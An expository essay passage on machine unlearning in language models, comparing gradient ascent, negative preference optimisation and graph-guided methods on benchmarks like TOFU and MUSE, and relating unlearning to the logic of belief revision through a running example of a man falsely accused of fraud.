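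Refusals also tend to spread to unrelated questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained this way often answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions. They consider this tolerable if the only aim is to prevent unwanted content, but not if the aim is to imitate a retrained model, which would give a fluent and usually wrong answer about an author missing from its training data. For a real person, a refusal can also do harm. If a chatbot discusses Dorian's garden freely but declines to discuss his legal history, a reader may well conclude that he has one.

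### Running training backwards

Training on the forget set made its answers probable, so an obvious way to undo this is to reverse the direction of training. *Gradient ascent* adjusts the weights to minimise

Loss(GA) = mean over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *F* is the forget set, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer to suppress, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current model gives to that answer. Ordinary training minimises the negative of the same quantity.

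The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. It is about −0.2 at a probability of 0.8, −6.9 at one in a thousand and −20.7 at one in a billion, so the program can always reduce the loss by making an improbable answer even less probable. The push also grows stronger as the answer becomes less likely. For a single token, the slope of log *p* with respect to the network's score for that token is 1 − *p*, which rises from 0.2 at a probability of 0.8 to 0.999 at one in a thousand. The same weights produce every other sentence, so these continued adjustments soon damage the model's ability to write at all.

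In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a small model forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. When they asked about the professions of one author's parents, a mechanic and a florist, the model just repeated the word "always". A larger model gave the same word when they asked which city the Acropolis is in.

The reply about the parents received 0.00, the best possible value, on three common measures of forgetting:

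- The first is the probability of the original answer, which had fallen to nothing.
- The second, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that the reply shares, in the same order, with the original answer. A string of "always" shares none.
- The third comes from the *truth ratio*, which divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true answer, after adjusting for length. Li and colleagues subtract this ratio from one and count negative results as zero. A broken model scores zero because it no longer favours the true answer over the false ones.

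All three give a good score when the right answer is absent, whatever has replaced it. Maini and colleagues had designed TOFU to avoid this. They compute the truth ratio for every forget-set question on both the unlearned model and the retrained one, then use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of ratios differ. Forget quality is the test's *p*-value, and a value below 0.05 means the models are distinguishable. They also combine nine measures of performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts into a utility score, using an average that falls close to zero if any of the nine does.

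By these standards gradient ascent fails. When Zhang and colleagues used it to remove 5 or 10 per cent of TOFU's fictitious authors, forget quality rose for a while but never reached 0.05, then fell close to zero as the model passed the point where it most resembled the retrained one and grew less like it. Stopping early can help, but they found no reliable pattern in when to stop. Unfortunately, as Yoon and colleagues note, several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted an answer as forgotten if the model did not reproduce it.

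### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss with one that has a floor. Their method, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which here is the one to forget:

Loss(NPO) = (2/*β*) · mean over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of log(1 + (*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*))^*β*)

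*p*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability the original model gave the answer. It stays fixed, so the fraction shows how far the answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began. *β* is a positive number the developer chooses. As the fraction approaches zero, the logarithm approaches log 1, which is zero, so lowering the answer's probability further brings almost no gain.

The slope of this loss is the slope of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example,

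*W* = 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*)

where *r* is the fraction *p*/*p*₀. At the start *r* is 1, so *W* is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With *β* = 0.1, a common setting, an answer that has become a thousand times less probable still receives two-thirds of the push, and one that has become ten billion times less probable receives less than a fifth. Such large falls are common because the probability of a whole answer is a product over many tokens. If *β* is close to zero, *W* stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

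On TOFU, when the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. It did so only with a *retain term*, a second term in the loss that continues ordinary training on the retain set. The retain term improved forgetting as well as utility, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with the wrong names, much as a retrained model does.

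### How much forgetting is too much

Unlearning proved harder on real text. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measured whether a model continues a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. It also measured the model's utility and how well that utility holds up when the forget set grows or requests arrive one after another.

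For the news articles, the original model scored 58.4 out of 100 on word-for-word continuation and 63.9 on questions about the content. Retraining without the articles lowered these scores to 20.8 and 33.1. They stayed above zero because some continuations are easy to guess and ROUGE, the metric for both scores, counts matches on ordinary words. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term both scored zero, but their scores on questions about other articles also fell to zero, from 55.2. When NPO included a term that keeps the model close to its original answers on the retain set, it scored 45.4 on questions about other articles, but it still scored 49.0 on the content it was meant to forget.

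Making an answer too unlikely can expose the person the suppression was meant to protect. An outsider can often recognise training text because the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Excessive suppression makes that probability unusually low, which is just as revealing. If a model gave the fraud charge against Dorian a far lower probability than the same charge against a random stranger, someone comparing the two could infer that the company had been asked to suppress it. Most of the methods Lee and colleagues tested left the probability noticeably too high or too low. For the news articles, the model closest to the retrained one on this measure was the one that gradient ascent had ruined.

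Utility also fell as the forget set grew, and fell again with each of four successive deletion requests. A company that receives such requests every week would soon notice the loss.

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) obtained results comparable to those of weight-changing methods by adding instructions to the prompt or filtering the output. They don't offer this as a general solution to unlearning. But if a filter can score well on such benchmarks without changing the model, a good score alone can't show that a method has removed anything from its weights.

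### The squeezing effect

A model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to one, so lowering the target answer's probability raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a user asks about Dorian's past and the model chooses among the answers below. The company trains the model until the first answer has a probability of 0.05, and the others keep their ratio of three to one.

| Answer | Before | Target pushed down | Paraphrase pushed down too |
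|---|---|---|---|
| "Dorian committed fraud" (target) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "He swindled his customers" (paraphrase) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The paraphrase receives 0.15/0.20 of the remaining 0.95, or about 0.71. A test for the original sentence would show its probability falling by 94 per cent, from 0.80 to 0.05, but the chance that the user reads some version of the accusation would only fall from 0.95 to 0.76. That chance could be higher than 0.76 if the answers compete directly, because each step of gradient ascent then raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, which increases the paraphrase's share of the remainder.

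Li and colleagues call this the *squeezing effect*. To look for it, they sampled many answers from an original TOFU model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most probable alternatives were the closest in meaning. During unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else. Under NPO they stayed probable, and the final answers were much closer in meaning to the forgotten ones than a retrained model's were.

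One invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered "She mainly writes in English." The automatic scores indicated success, because the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20. But English is an easy guess, so the answer is weak evidence that the model retained the fact. Some of the paper's other examples are weaker still, because the question contains the fact that the model supposedly retained. One question mentions an author's childhood in Taipei, and the paper counts an answer that also mentions Taipei as a failure. The model also still named the novel "The Village That Vanished" after NPO, which is stronger evidence because a model that had never read about the book would be unlikely to guess its title.

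### Suppressing the alternatives as well

Li and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which use the model's own predictions to decide what else to suppress. The first, BS-T, works on single tokens. Gradient ascent pushes down only the token that appears in the unwanted answer. BS-T pushes down a mixture,

*t* = *λq* + (1 − *λ*)*e*

where *e* puts all the weight on that token, *q* spreads the weight over the *k* tokens that the model currently finds most probable at that point, and *λ* sets the balance. In one experiment the best values were *λ* = 0.2 and *k* = 10. The second remedy, BS-S, works on whole answers. It has the model answer each forget-set prompt several times, adds these answers to the forget set, and suppresses them together with the original. This takes longer and needs more memory, since every additional answer enlarges the training data.

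On TOFU, BS-S's gain over NPO depended on the size of the forget set. Li and colleagues combined forgetting and utility into one score and tested a model with 8 billion weights. When the forget set held a tenth of the authors, BS-S scored 0.64 and NPO 0.63, against 0.65 for a retrained model. With a twentieth of the authors the gap was wider, at 0.60 for BS-S and 0.53 for NPO, against 0.62 for retraining. With only two authors to forget, BS-S scored 0.49, well short of the retrained model's 0.62.

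They also used WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. BS-S lowered a model's accuracy from 64 to 26 per cent in biology and from 45 to 27 per cent in cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58 to 54 per cent, whereas NPO lowered it to 44. This is a good result for a safety team, but WMDP has no retrained reference model, so it measures lost performance and can't show whether the influence of any particular data is gone.

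The Harry Potter part of MUSE shows how much the judgement of an unlearning method depends on what the method is supposed to remove. The table shows results from Li and colleagues, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, and SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Model | Word-for-word continuation | Questions about the books | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
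| Original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| SimNPO | 22.0 | 30.1 | 60.1 |
| BS-S | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

Li and colleagues describe the zeros as complete forgetting and SimNPO's forgetting as far from complete. That is right for output suppression, but SimNPO did better at data removal, because it came close to the retrained model on all three measures and BS-S missed all three by a wide margin. On the news articles, BS-S's forgetting scores were close to the retrained model's, though with lower utility.

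Suppressing the alternatives also does not determine what the model will say instead. In the third column of the Dorian table, "everything else" has a probability of 0.90, and it could include a different crime. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model answered that her works were "predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect". Li and colleagues treat this as a success, since it breaks the link with the true answer. The false answer is harmless because the author is fictional, but a company that had suppressed one false claim about a real person would not want the model to make another. BS-S often produced garbled sentences instead of the fact.

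The paper uses "beliefs" to mean the tokens and answers that a model would produce with most confidence. This is much narrower than the sense in which a belief is a claim that the model treats as true and uses in further inferences. BS-S samples replies to the prompts in the forget set, so it can find many ways of accusing Dorian when someone asks about his past. It won't find a low credit rating for him unless the forget set includes a question about credit.

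### Between suppression and collapse

Sometimes the unwanted output is a way of explaining events rather than a specific sentence. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to suppress two political narratives in four multilingual models of about 12 billion weights each. One narrative is that NATO's expansion forced Russia to attack Ukraine, and the other is that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They asked each model directly for such an explanation, kept the answers that a human annotator judged to endorse the narrative, and used those answers as the forget set for gradient ascent, NPO and two methods with retain terms. They make no claim about which training data the narratives came from, so their aim is to suppress what the models say.

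The LENS test presents the narrative to the model at four levels. The first is a direct request to explain why NATO's expansion forced the war. At the second level, the model has to give the reasoning of commentators who make this claim, and at the third it has to compare the claim with an explanation that stresses Russia's own decision. The fourth level replaces the names with letters, so that an alliance A expands near B and B then attacks C.

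To choose among the versions of a model saved during training, Makovska and Fletcher calculate

SCE = *s* · (1 − *g*)²

where *s* is the fraction of the original endorsements that have disappeared and *g* is the share of answers that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. If a model endorsed the narrative in 40 of 50 answers before unlearning and in 10 afterwards, with 5 answers unusable, then *s* is 0.75, *g* is 0.1 and the score is about 0.61. A model that only repeated "always" would score zero.

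The best versions usually came from the middle of training. Early versions still endorsed the narrative, and many late ones had stopped only because their answers no longer made sense. In the selected versions, endorsements of the NATO narrative fell by 74 per cent for direct requests, 66 per cent for attributed claims and 70 per cent for comparisons. Endorsements of the Taiwan narrative fell by 77, 68 and 58 per cent respectively. Training on direct answers therefore reduced endorsements in other framings too, though unevenly. When the names were removed, a few models began to fill in the real countries along with the NATO narrative. Such answers rose from none to 43 out of 27,720, a small increase but the opposite of the intended effect.

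These percentages rely on an automatic classifier, and about a quarter of the answers it flagged in a calibration set did not meet the annotator's strict definition of endorsement. A model can also score well even when unlearning has damaged its other answers. On the Taiwan narrative in English, one model scored a perfect 1.00, but its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step) was 220 on ordinary answers that it should have kept. Another model scored 0.98 with a perplexity of 1.7.

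After unlearning, one model generated this explanation of the war: "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." Makovska and Fletcher interpret such replies as a shift in the model's explanation of the war, not the erasure of a narrative. They also warn that suppressing a narrative can affect legitimate political and historical discussion.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression is a reasonable choice when all the harm comes from someone reading the output. If a chatbot recites a private person's home address, blocking the address prevents most of what that person fears. The operator can act at once, without searching the training data, and can adjust the rule as complaints come in. Filters are also reversible. If a court later found that Dorian had committed fraud after all, the company could switch his filter off, whereas a company that had retrained without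 the posts would have to train the model on them again. Even suppression methods that change weights use negligible compute compared with retraining, according to Lee and colleagues.

Suppression protects people only while it holds, and researchers have often recovered suppressed information by rewording the question or training the model a little further. A filter also gives no protection when someone runs a copy of the model without it. In noyb's *AI hallucinations*, the group's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli objects on principle that companies can't simply hide false information from users while still processing it internally. noyb is a party to the dispute, and it is unsettled whether a model's weights "process" a claim in the legal sense, but the practical worry behind the objection is sound.

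Suppose the model rates Dorian a poor credit risk with a probability of 0.70, and would do so with a probability of 0.20 if it had never been trained on the accusation. A filter on the word "fraud" leaves that probability at 0.70. NPO might lower the probability of the accusation from 0.90 to 0.02, but its loss covers only the prompts and answers in the forget set. The probability of the poor credit rating might also change because the weights are shared, but the loss doesn't determine in which direction.

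If the retain set includes questions about people's credit, the retain term can even keep Dorian's rating from improving, because it penalizes departures from the original model's answers. This follows from Li and colleagues' definition of the goal, under which the unlearned model should answer much as the original did except on the forget-set prompts and their rephrasings. The lender's question is neither of these, so a rating that stays at 0.70 counts as a success under that definition.

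## Removing a belief and what depends on it

Removing a belief requires more than suppressing outputs that mention it. If the alleged fraud is the only reason for Dorian's poor credit rating, and the rating stays at 0.70, the removal has failed even if the model never mentions fraud again.

A short calculation shows how far the rating should fall. Suppose the model would call a known fraudster a poor risk with a probability of 0.76, and an otherwise similar person with a probability of 0.20. If its answers fit together, its rating of Dorian should be

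Pr(poor risk) = 0.76 · Pr(fraud) + 0.20 · (1 − Pr(fraud))

With Pr(fraud) at 0.90, the rating is 0.70. Data removal that cancels only the effect of the twelve posts would lower Pr(fraud) to 0.40 and the rating to 0.42. Belief removal would lower Pr(fraud) to the value the model assigns to a stranger, say 0.01, and the rating to 0.21.

### When a model has a belief

A model that completes "Dorian is a" with "fraud" may only have memorised a string of words. It is useful to say that the model believes the claim when the claim also appears in its answers to reworded prompts, affects inferences such as his credit rating, and doesn't depend on instructions about what to say. The last condition is needed because a model told to play Dorian's accuser will call him a fraudster whether or not it believes he is one, and a model told never to mention fraud may still rate him as if he had committed it.

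Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes two such views. In the first, from Andreas (2022), a model trained on text by many authors simulates those authors, and any beliefs belong to whichever author it is simulating. In the second, a model is more like a database, which does not aim to be consistent, so the people who built it are to blame for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues reply that companies train chatbots further to give true and consistent answers, and they cite an argument that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. They concede that nobody knows how much this training has changed what models do.

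Belief removal can proceed without settling this. On a minimal functional account, "the model believes that Dorian committed fraud" means only that its answers and inferences show the pattern described above across the situations where people use it. The account allows for degrees of belief and doesn't require a single author behind the answers. The sceptics' point still matters for testing, because an edit might change what the model says as a helpful assistant but leave the accusation in its imitation of a forum user. Hase and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason edits often fail to carry over between contexts.

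### Giving up a belief

Logicians studied how to remove beliefs long before language models existed. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson asked how to eliminate a statement from a theory. They represent beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains everything that follows logically from it. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) mentions the philosopher Isaac Levi's suggestion that *K* contains what a person is committed to believing, including things they don't actually believe.

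*Contraction* removes a sentence *p* from *K*. The result, *K* ÷ *p*, should satisfy six conditions:

- **Closure:** *K* ÷ *p* contains everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** *K* ÷ *p* does not contain *p*, unless *p* is a truth of logic.
- **Inclusion:** *K* ÷ *p* contains nothing that was not in *K*.
- **Vacuity:** if *p* was not in *K*, nothing changes.
- **Extensionality:** removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result.
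- **Recovery:** putting *p* back restores everything that was in *K*.

In Dorian's case, suppose *K* contains "Dorian committed fraud" and "fraudsters may not work in the trade". It follows that Dorian may not work in the trade. To remove this conclusion, one has to give up at least one of the premises, since otherwise closure would bring the conclusion back. Giving up either the accusation or the rule is enough, and neither choice preserves strictly more beliefs than the other, so logic doesn't determine which premise should go.

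Logic alone doesn't determine which premise to remove, so the theory needs another criterion. One proposal ranks beliefs by how much they explain, so that a general law outranks a single fact. This would keep the rule about fraudsters and drop the accusation, which also suits Dorian. If he asks the company to remove the accusation itself, no ranking is needed because his request specifies the premise.

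Contraction leaves the matter open afterwards, so the model would have no view on whether Dorian committed fraud. *Revision* goes further and adds a new belief, such as that he did not commit it. If *f* stands for the accusation and ¬*f* for its denial, the standard definition is

*K* ∗ ¬*f* = (*K* ÷ *f*) + ¬*f*

so revision first removes the old belief and then adds the new one with its consequences. A man who once committed fraud and wants people to forget it would ask for contraction. Dorian is innocent, so he might well prefer revision.

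### Basic and derived beliefs

A logically closed set of beliefs doesn't distinguish beliefs learned directly from those inferred from other beliefs, and this difference matters for unlearning. Suppose two models both believe that Dorian committed fraud and that he may not work in the trade. One was trained on both claims. The other was trained only on the fraud claim and the rule that people who commit fraud may not work in the trade, and it inferred that Dorian is banned. If the fraud claim is removed from both models, only the second should also lose the belief that he is banned.

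The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson represents the difference with a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs held independently of others. Every other belief is a logical consequence of the base and is lost once the base no longer implies it. In his theory, a *kernel* for a claim is a set of basic beliefs that together imply the claim, but would not if any one of them were left out. To remove the claim, one has to remove at least one belief from every kernel.

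Suppose the base also contains the beliefs that Dorian let his licence lapse and that nobody may work in the trade without one. The ban now has two kernels, so removing the accusation leaves the ban in place. That is the right result for Dorian's request, because the lapsed licence is a separate ground for the ban. Removing the ban itself would mean removing one premise from each kernel, and there are four minimal ways to do that. With ten such two-premise kernels, no two sharing a premise, there would be 1,024.

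In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program that does this kind of bookkeeping, called a *reason maintenance system*. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes a simplified form of the system, in which every reason has three parts, (*I*, *O*, *c*). The program accepts the conclusion *c* if it accepts everything in the list *I* and nothing in the list *O*. When a reason disappears, the program drops only the beliefs that no longer have an independent justification.

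Beliefs must not count as justified only because they support each other. A model might infer that Dorian is a poor credit risk because he committed fraud, and find the fraud more plausible because he is a poor credit risk. Once the posts and articles no longer count as evidence, a reason maintenance system would drop both beliefs, but a method that only checks whether the remaining beliefs fit together could keep both.

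The list *O* lets us state defaults, such as "treat Dorian as creditworthy unless he committed fraud". When the accusation is removed, the default applies again and determines what the model should believe instead, which suppression methods do not specify.

A neural network keeps no such list of reasons, so a developer who wants a model to drop a belief and everything that depends only on it has to work out from outside the model which beliefs depend on which others. Experiments that Doyle mentions found that people, too, rarely remember why they believe something.

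### Why putting a belief back should not restore everything

Recovery is the most disputed of the six conditions. In symbols it is

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

Recovery, the principle that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs, gives sensible results in some cases but not others. Someone who stops believing there is a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, returns to her earlier state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and hence that he is a criminal. New information leads her to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. She then learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery implies that she must once again believe he is a mass murderer.

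The trouble comes from the conditional "if George is a criminal, then he is a mass murderer". It follows from her original belief that he is a mass murderer, so it was in *K*, and recovery requires her to keep it. When she learns of the shoplifting, she therefore concludes again that he is a mass murderer. A belief base avoids this problem because the conditional was only derived from the belief about mass murder, so it is removed along with that belief.

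Unlearning could leave something similar in a language model. The model might be unlikely to accuse Dorian of fraud when a user simply asks about him, but much more likely to do so when the user mentions that he once paid a parking fine. In that case, the model has stopped making the accusation unprompted but still links any wrongdoing by Dorian to fraud.

### What a forget set leaves undecided

In a later talk, *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase describes unlearning as a special case of rational belief revision, in which a model gives up an old belief without having to adopt a new one. He also raises the objection that unlearning may really be about preventing leaks or filtering content. Some early work on language models did define the task as forgetting particular sequences of tokens. That definition may be enough for a leaked phone number, from which very little follows, but it isn't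 enough for an accusation, from which much more can follow.

If unlearning is belief revision, sorting training examples into a forget set and a retain set doesn't define the task, because it doesn't settle which related answers should change. In Hase's example, a model has to unlearn who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. Its answers might also need to change when a user asks how many men have held the office, or who was deputy prime minister that year. Some of these ripple effects are desirable, but people disagree about which ones.

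Deciding how far the removal should reach is necessary only when the goal is to remove the claim itself. For data removal, the standard for every related answer is a model retrained without the forget set. If that model still outputs the same deputy's name, the unlearned model should too.

The second problem Hase raises is missing context. Editing datasets typically contain claims such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source or evidence, and Hase asks why a model should trust them. He cites findings that models learn surprising claims more slowly and can learn which sources deserve trust. In Dorian's case, the company could train the model on "Dorian did not commit fraud", or on a statement in which the forum users admit that they made the story up. Unlike the bare denial, the admission explains why the posts are worthless, undermines the two articles if the journalists relied on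 the posts, and casts doubt on whatever else the same users wrote.

Hase and colleagues add that developers have two incompatible aims. Developers want a model to accept any correction from them, however strange, and to resist strangers who try to persuade it of something false. A sentence without a source doesn't indicate whether it comes from the developer or a stranger.

Another obstacle is that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. If it is 95 per cent confident in a claim, it can answer "Yes" with a probability of 0.95, or always answer "Yes, I am 95% sure of it". Lowering one kind of confidence needn't lower the other. If the company reduced the model's confidence in Dorian's guilt to 5 per cent, the model might flatly call him a fraudster in one answer out of twenty, or it might tell every user that there is a 5 per cent chance he is a fraudster. Both would hurt him, and a test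 that measured only token probabilities would miss the second harm.

### An edit with known consequences

Researchers can measure ripple effects exactly if they control all of a model's training data. Hase and colleagues generated a training text of 204 million tokens about an invented world, using names and properties from the database Wikidata. Some properties depended on others, and a person's occupation, for example, depended on their place of education. The researchers trained a small language model with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a statistical model to the same data. The statistical model used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each occupation should become when someone's place of education changed.

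They then edited the language model by training it briefly on one new fact at a time, and tested it on 5,000 cases. One edit changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change.

This was typical. When an edit should have changed a dependent fact, the model always gave the new fact correctly, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But it answered the dependent question correctly in only 1 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent before the edit. The model also failed to connect a sentence with the same sentence followed by "is true".

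This failure is less serious than it looks, partly because the model was trained on repeated, direct statements that Coates was a producer. In the invented world, those statements were not independent evidence, since occupation depended only on education. For a real person they would be, and a reasonable reader might still believe them after learning that she had gone to a different university. The model was also tiny and reasoned badly even before the edit, and Hase and colleagues expect that a larger one might do better. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can pass every check on the edited fact, and every check for damage elsewhere, without changing anything that depends on the fact.

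### Facts a model can work out again

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning methods remove the premises of a fact along with the fact itself. They write facts as triples, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), and use rules to derive some facts from others:

(*X*, husband, *Z*) ∧ (*Y*, father, *Z*) → (*X*, child, *Y*)

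If Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, the rule implies that Wyatt is Camila's child. A method has *deeply unlearned* a fact if the rules and the facts left in the model don't imply it. To deeply unlearn that Wyatt is Camila's child, a method must remove that fact and either the fact about her husband or the fact about his father.

Let *K* be the facts that the model knew at first, *U* the facts that the method removed, and *U*∗ the minimal sufficient set that *U* covers best. Then

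Recall = |*U* ∩ *U*∗| / |*U*∗|

Accuracy = |(*K* \ *U*∗) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U*∗|

where the bars count the facts in a set. Suppose the model knows ten facts, including these three. If the method removes only the target, recall is 1/2, because one of the two necessary facts is gone, and accuracy is 8/8. If it removes all three, recall is 1, but accuracy falls to 7/8 because one removal was unnecessary.

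Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four language models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that first train a copy of the model heavily on the target fact. The task vector method then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the change in the copy's weights. The Who's Harry Potter method lowers the probability of words that training made more likely in the copy.

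The table gives accuracy once a method had reached a recall of at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Even in the best result, forgetting one fact made the model lose 23 per cent of the facts it should have kept. The losses fell mostly on related facts. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family facts.

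The task is difficult partly because removing a single relationship could require removing more than ten others. For over half of the facts, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove, and the unlearning methods had no information about any of them.

These are small models from 2024 and earlier, and Wu and colleagues didn't test any method with a retain term, though one would probably have preserved more. The larger models did better, perhaps because they represented the connections between facts more accurately. The rules are also simpler than real family relationships. In real life, Camila's husband could have a son from an earlier marriage, so her marriage would be good evidence that Wyatt is her child, but not proof.

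### Following the routes of support

If a method needs to know what supports a claim, a developer could try to work that out first. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has to forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. The training data might also include the statement that Acme's largest strategic investment this year is worth about $850 million. Unless the developer deals with that statement too, someone could still use the model to help reconstruct the secret.

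Their method, GraphSU, starts from the examples that a request names, which they call seeds, and looks for others that may support the same facts. It treats each training example as a point in a network and connects two examples more strongly if they share names, relationships or values, if they have similar meanings, or if training on them would push the model in similar directions. It then gives every example a score by repeating

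*r* ← (1 − *ρ*)*P*ᵀ*r* + *ρs*

Here *r* lists the scores, *s* is spread evenly over the seeds, and *P* gives the strength of each connection as a share of the total strength of all connections from the same example. An example gets a high score if a random walk through the network would visit it often. At each step, the walk jumps back to a random seed with probability *ρ* and otherwise follows a connection, usually a strong one. The method applies its full forgetting loss to the seeds and a weaker version to the high-scoring neighbours.

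To test GraphSU, Khan and colleagues asked each model about the forgotten material in several ways, including paraphrases, aliases, related facts and reversed questions. They counted a reply as a leak if it was very close in meaning to the forgotten answer. The table compares leaks when they applied the loss only to the seeds with leaks when they also applied it to the neighbours added by the graph. PISTOL is a benchmark of interconnected facts.

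| Model and benchmark | Whole answer | Everything about a person or thing | Part of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | 93.3% → 46.8% | 96.3% → 54.6% | 100.0% → 81.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | 56.3% → 6.8% | 26.3% → 4.7% | 41.4% → 29.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | 93.7% → 13.3% | 25.1% → 15.5% | 94.3% → 87.0% |

The graph reduced leaks in every case, and since the loss was the same, the reduction must come from the wider choice of examples. The graph worked poorly when the model had to forget part of an answer and keep the rest. Dorian's situation is similar, because a single article might mention both the fraud and his garden. On the Llama model, forgetting whole answers also nearly doubled the perplexity on retained examples, from 1.05 to 1.96. Khan and colleagues note that they measured how easily prompts can recover the facts, which doesn't establish whether the facts are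 gone from the model.

The graph measures relatedness, which isn't quite the same as support. An article reporting that a court cleared Dorian of fraud would share his name and the word "fraud" with the accusing posts, so it would probably get a high score. The method might then suppress the best evidence in his favour. Khan and colleagues note that their graph cannot represent evidence against a claim, and leave this to future work.

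Their ideal definition of support can also miss some of the support. It counts an example outside the seeds as support if retraining without that one example would make the target noticeably harder to recover. While the posts about Dorian remain, neither article might count as support, although the two together can sustain the accusation once the posts are gone. The graph could do better than this definition because it would connect the articles to the posts through Dorian's name.

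### Can a conclusion go while its premises stay?

According to a general argument, much of this effort is hopeless because a model that keeps two premises and can still reason can always work out their conclusion again. To remove the conclusion, a developer has to either remove a premise, which damages other knowledge, or weaken the model's reasoning, which damages almost everything.

The argument is sound for a perfect reasoner, because it follows from the closure and success conditions, but existing models are not perfect reasoners. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, gradient ascent could make a model forget the target fact with little damage to the others, even though the premises might remain. The model that Hase and colleagues edited didn't infer the consequences of what it had just learned. A conclusion can therefore disappear from a model's answers just because the model fails to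 infer it.

This is poor protection, though. It weakens as models get better at reasoning, especially if they work through a problem step by step before answering. Even if the model can't reason, a person could ask it who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, then draw the conclusion themselves.

A developer might instead try to make the model apply the rule about fathers and husbands to everyone except Camila. This is in effect output suppression applied to an inference. The model would have to learn the exception separately from the rule and recognise Camila under every description. An exception for Dorian that depended on his name could fail if someone asked about the gardener from number nine.

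The argument also applies only to claims that follow from something else. Nothing about Dorian's business or his garden implies that he committed fraud. If the posts and articles no longer affect the model and no other text repeats the charge, the model has nothing to derive the accusation from, however well it reasons. It could still guess, but no more confidently than it would about a stranger with a similar history. Rare and isolated claims are therefore much better candidates for belief removal than, say, a fact of chemistry that follows from what textbooks teach.

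### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Even after a concept is perfectly removed, a user can supply what is missing. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is also big and striped. Suppose a company completely removes the concept of a tiger. It can't also remove "big" or "striped" without damaging what the model knows about zebras. A user can then explain in one sentence what a tiger is, and the model can reason about tigers as before.

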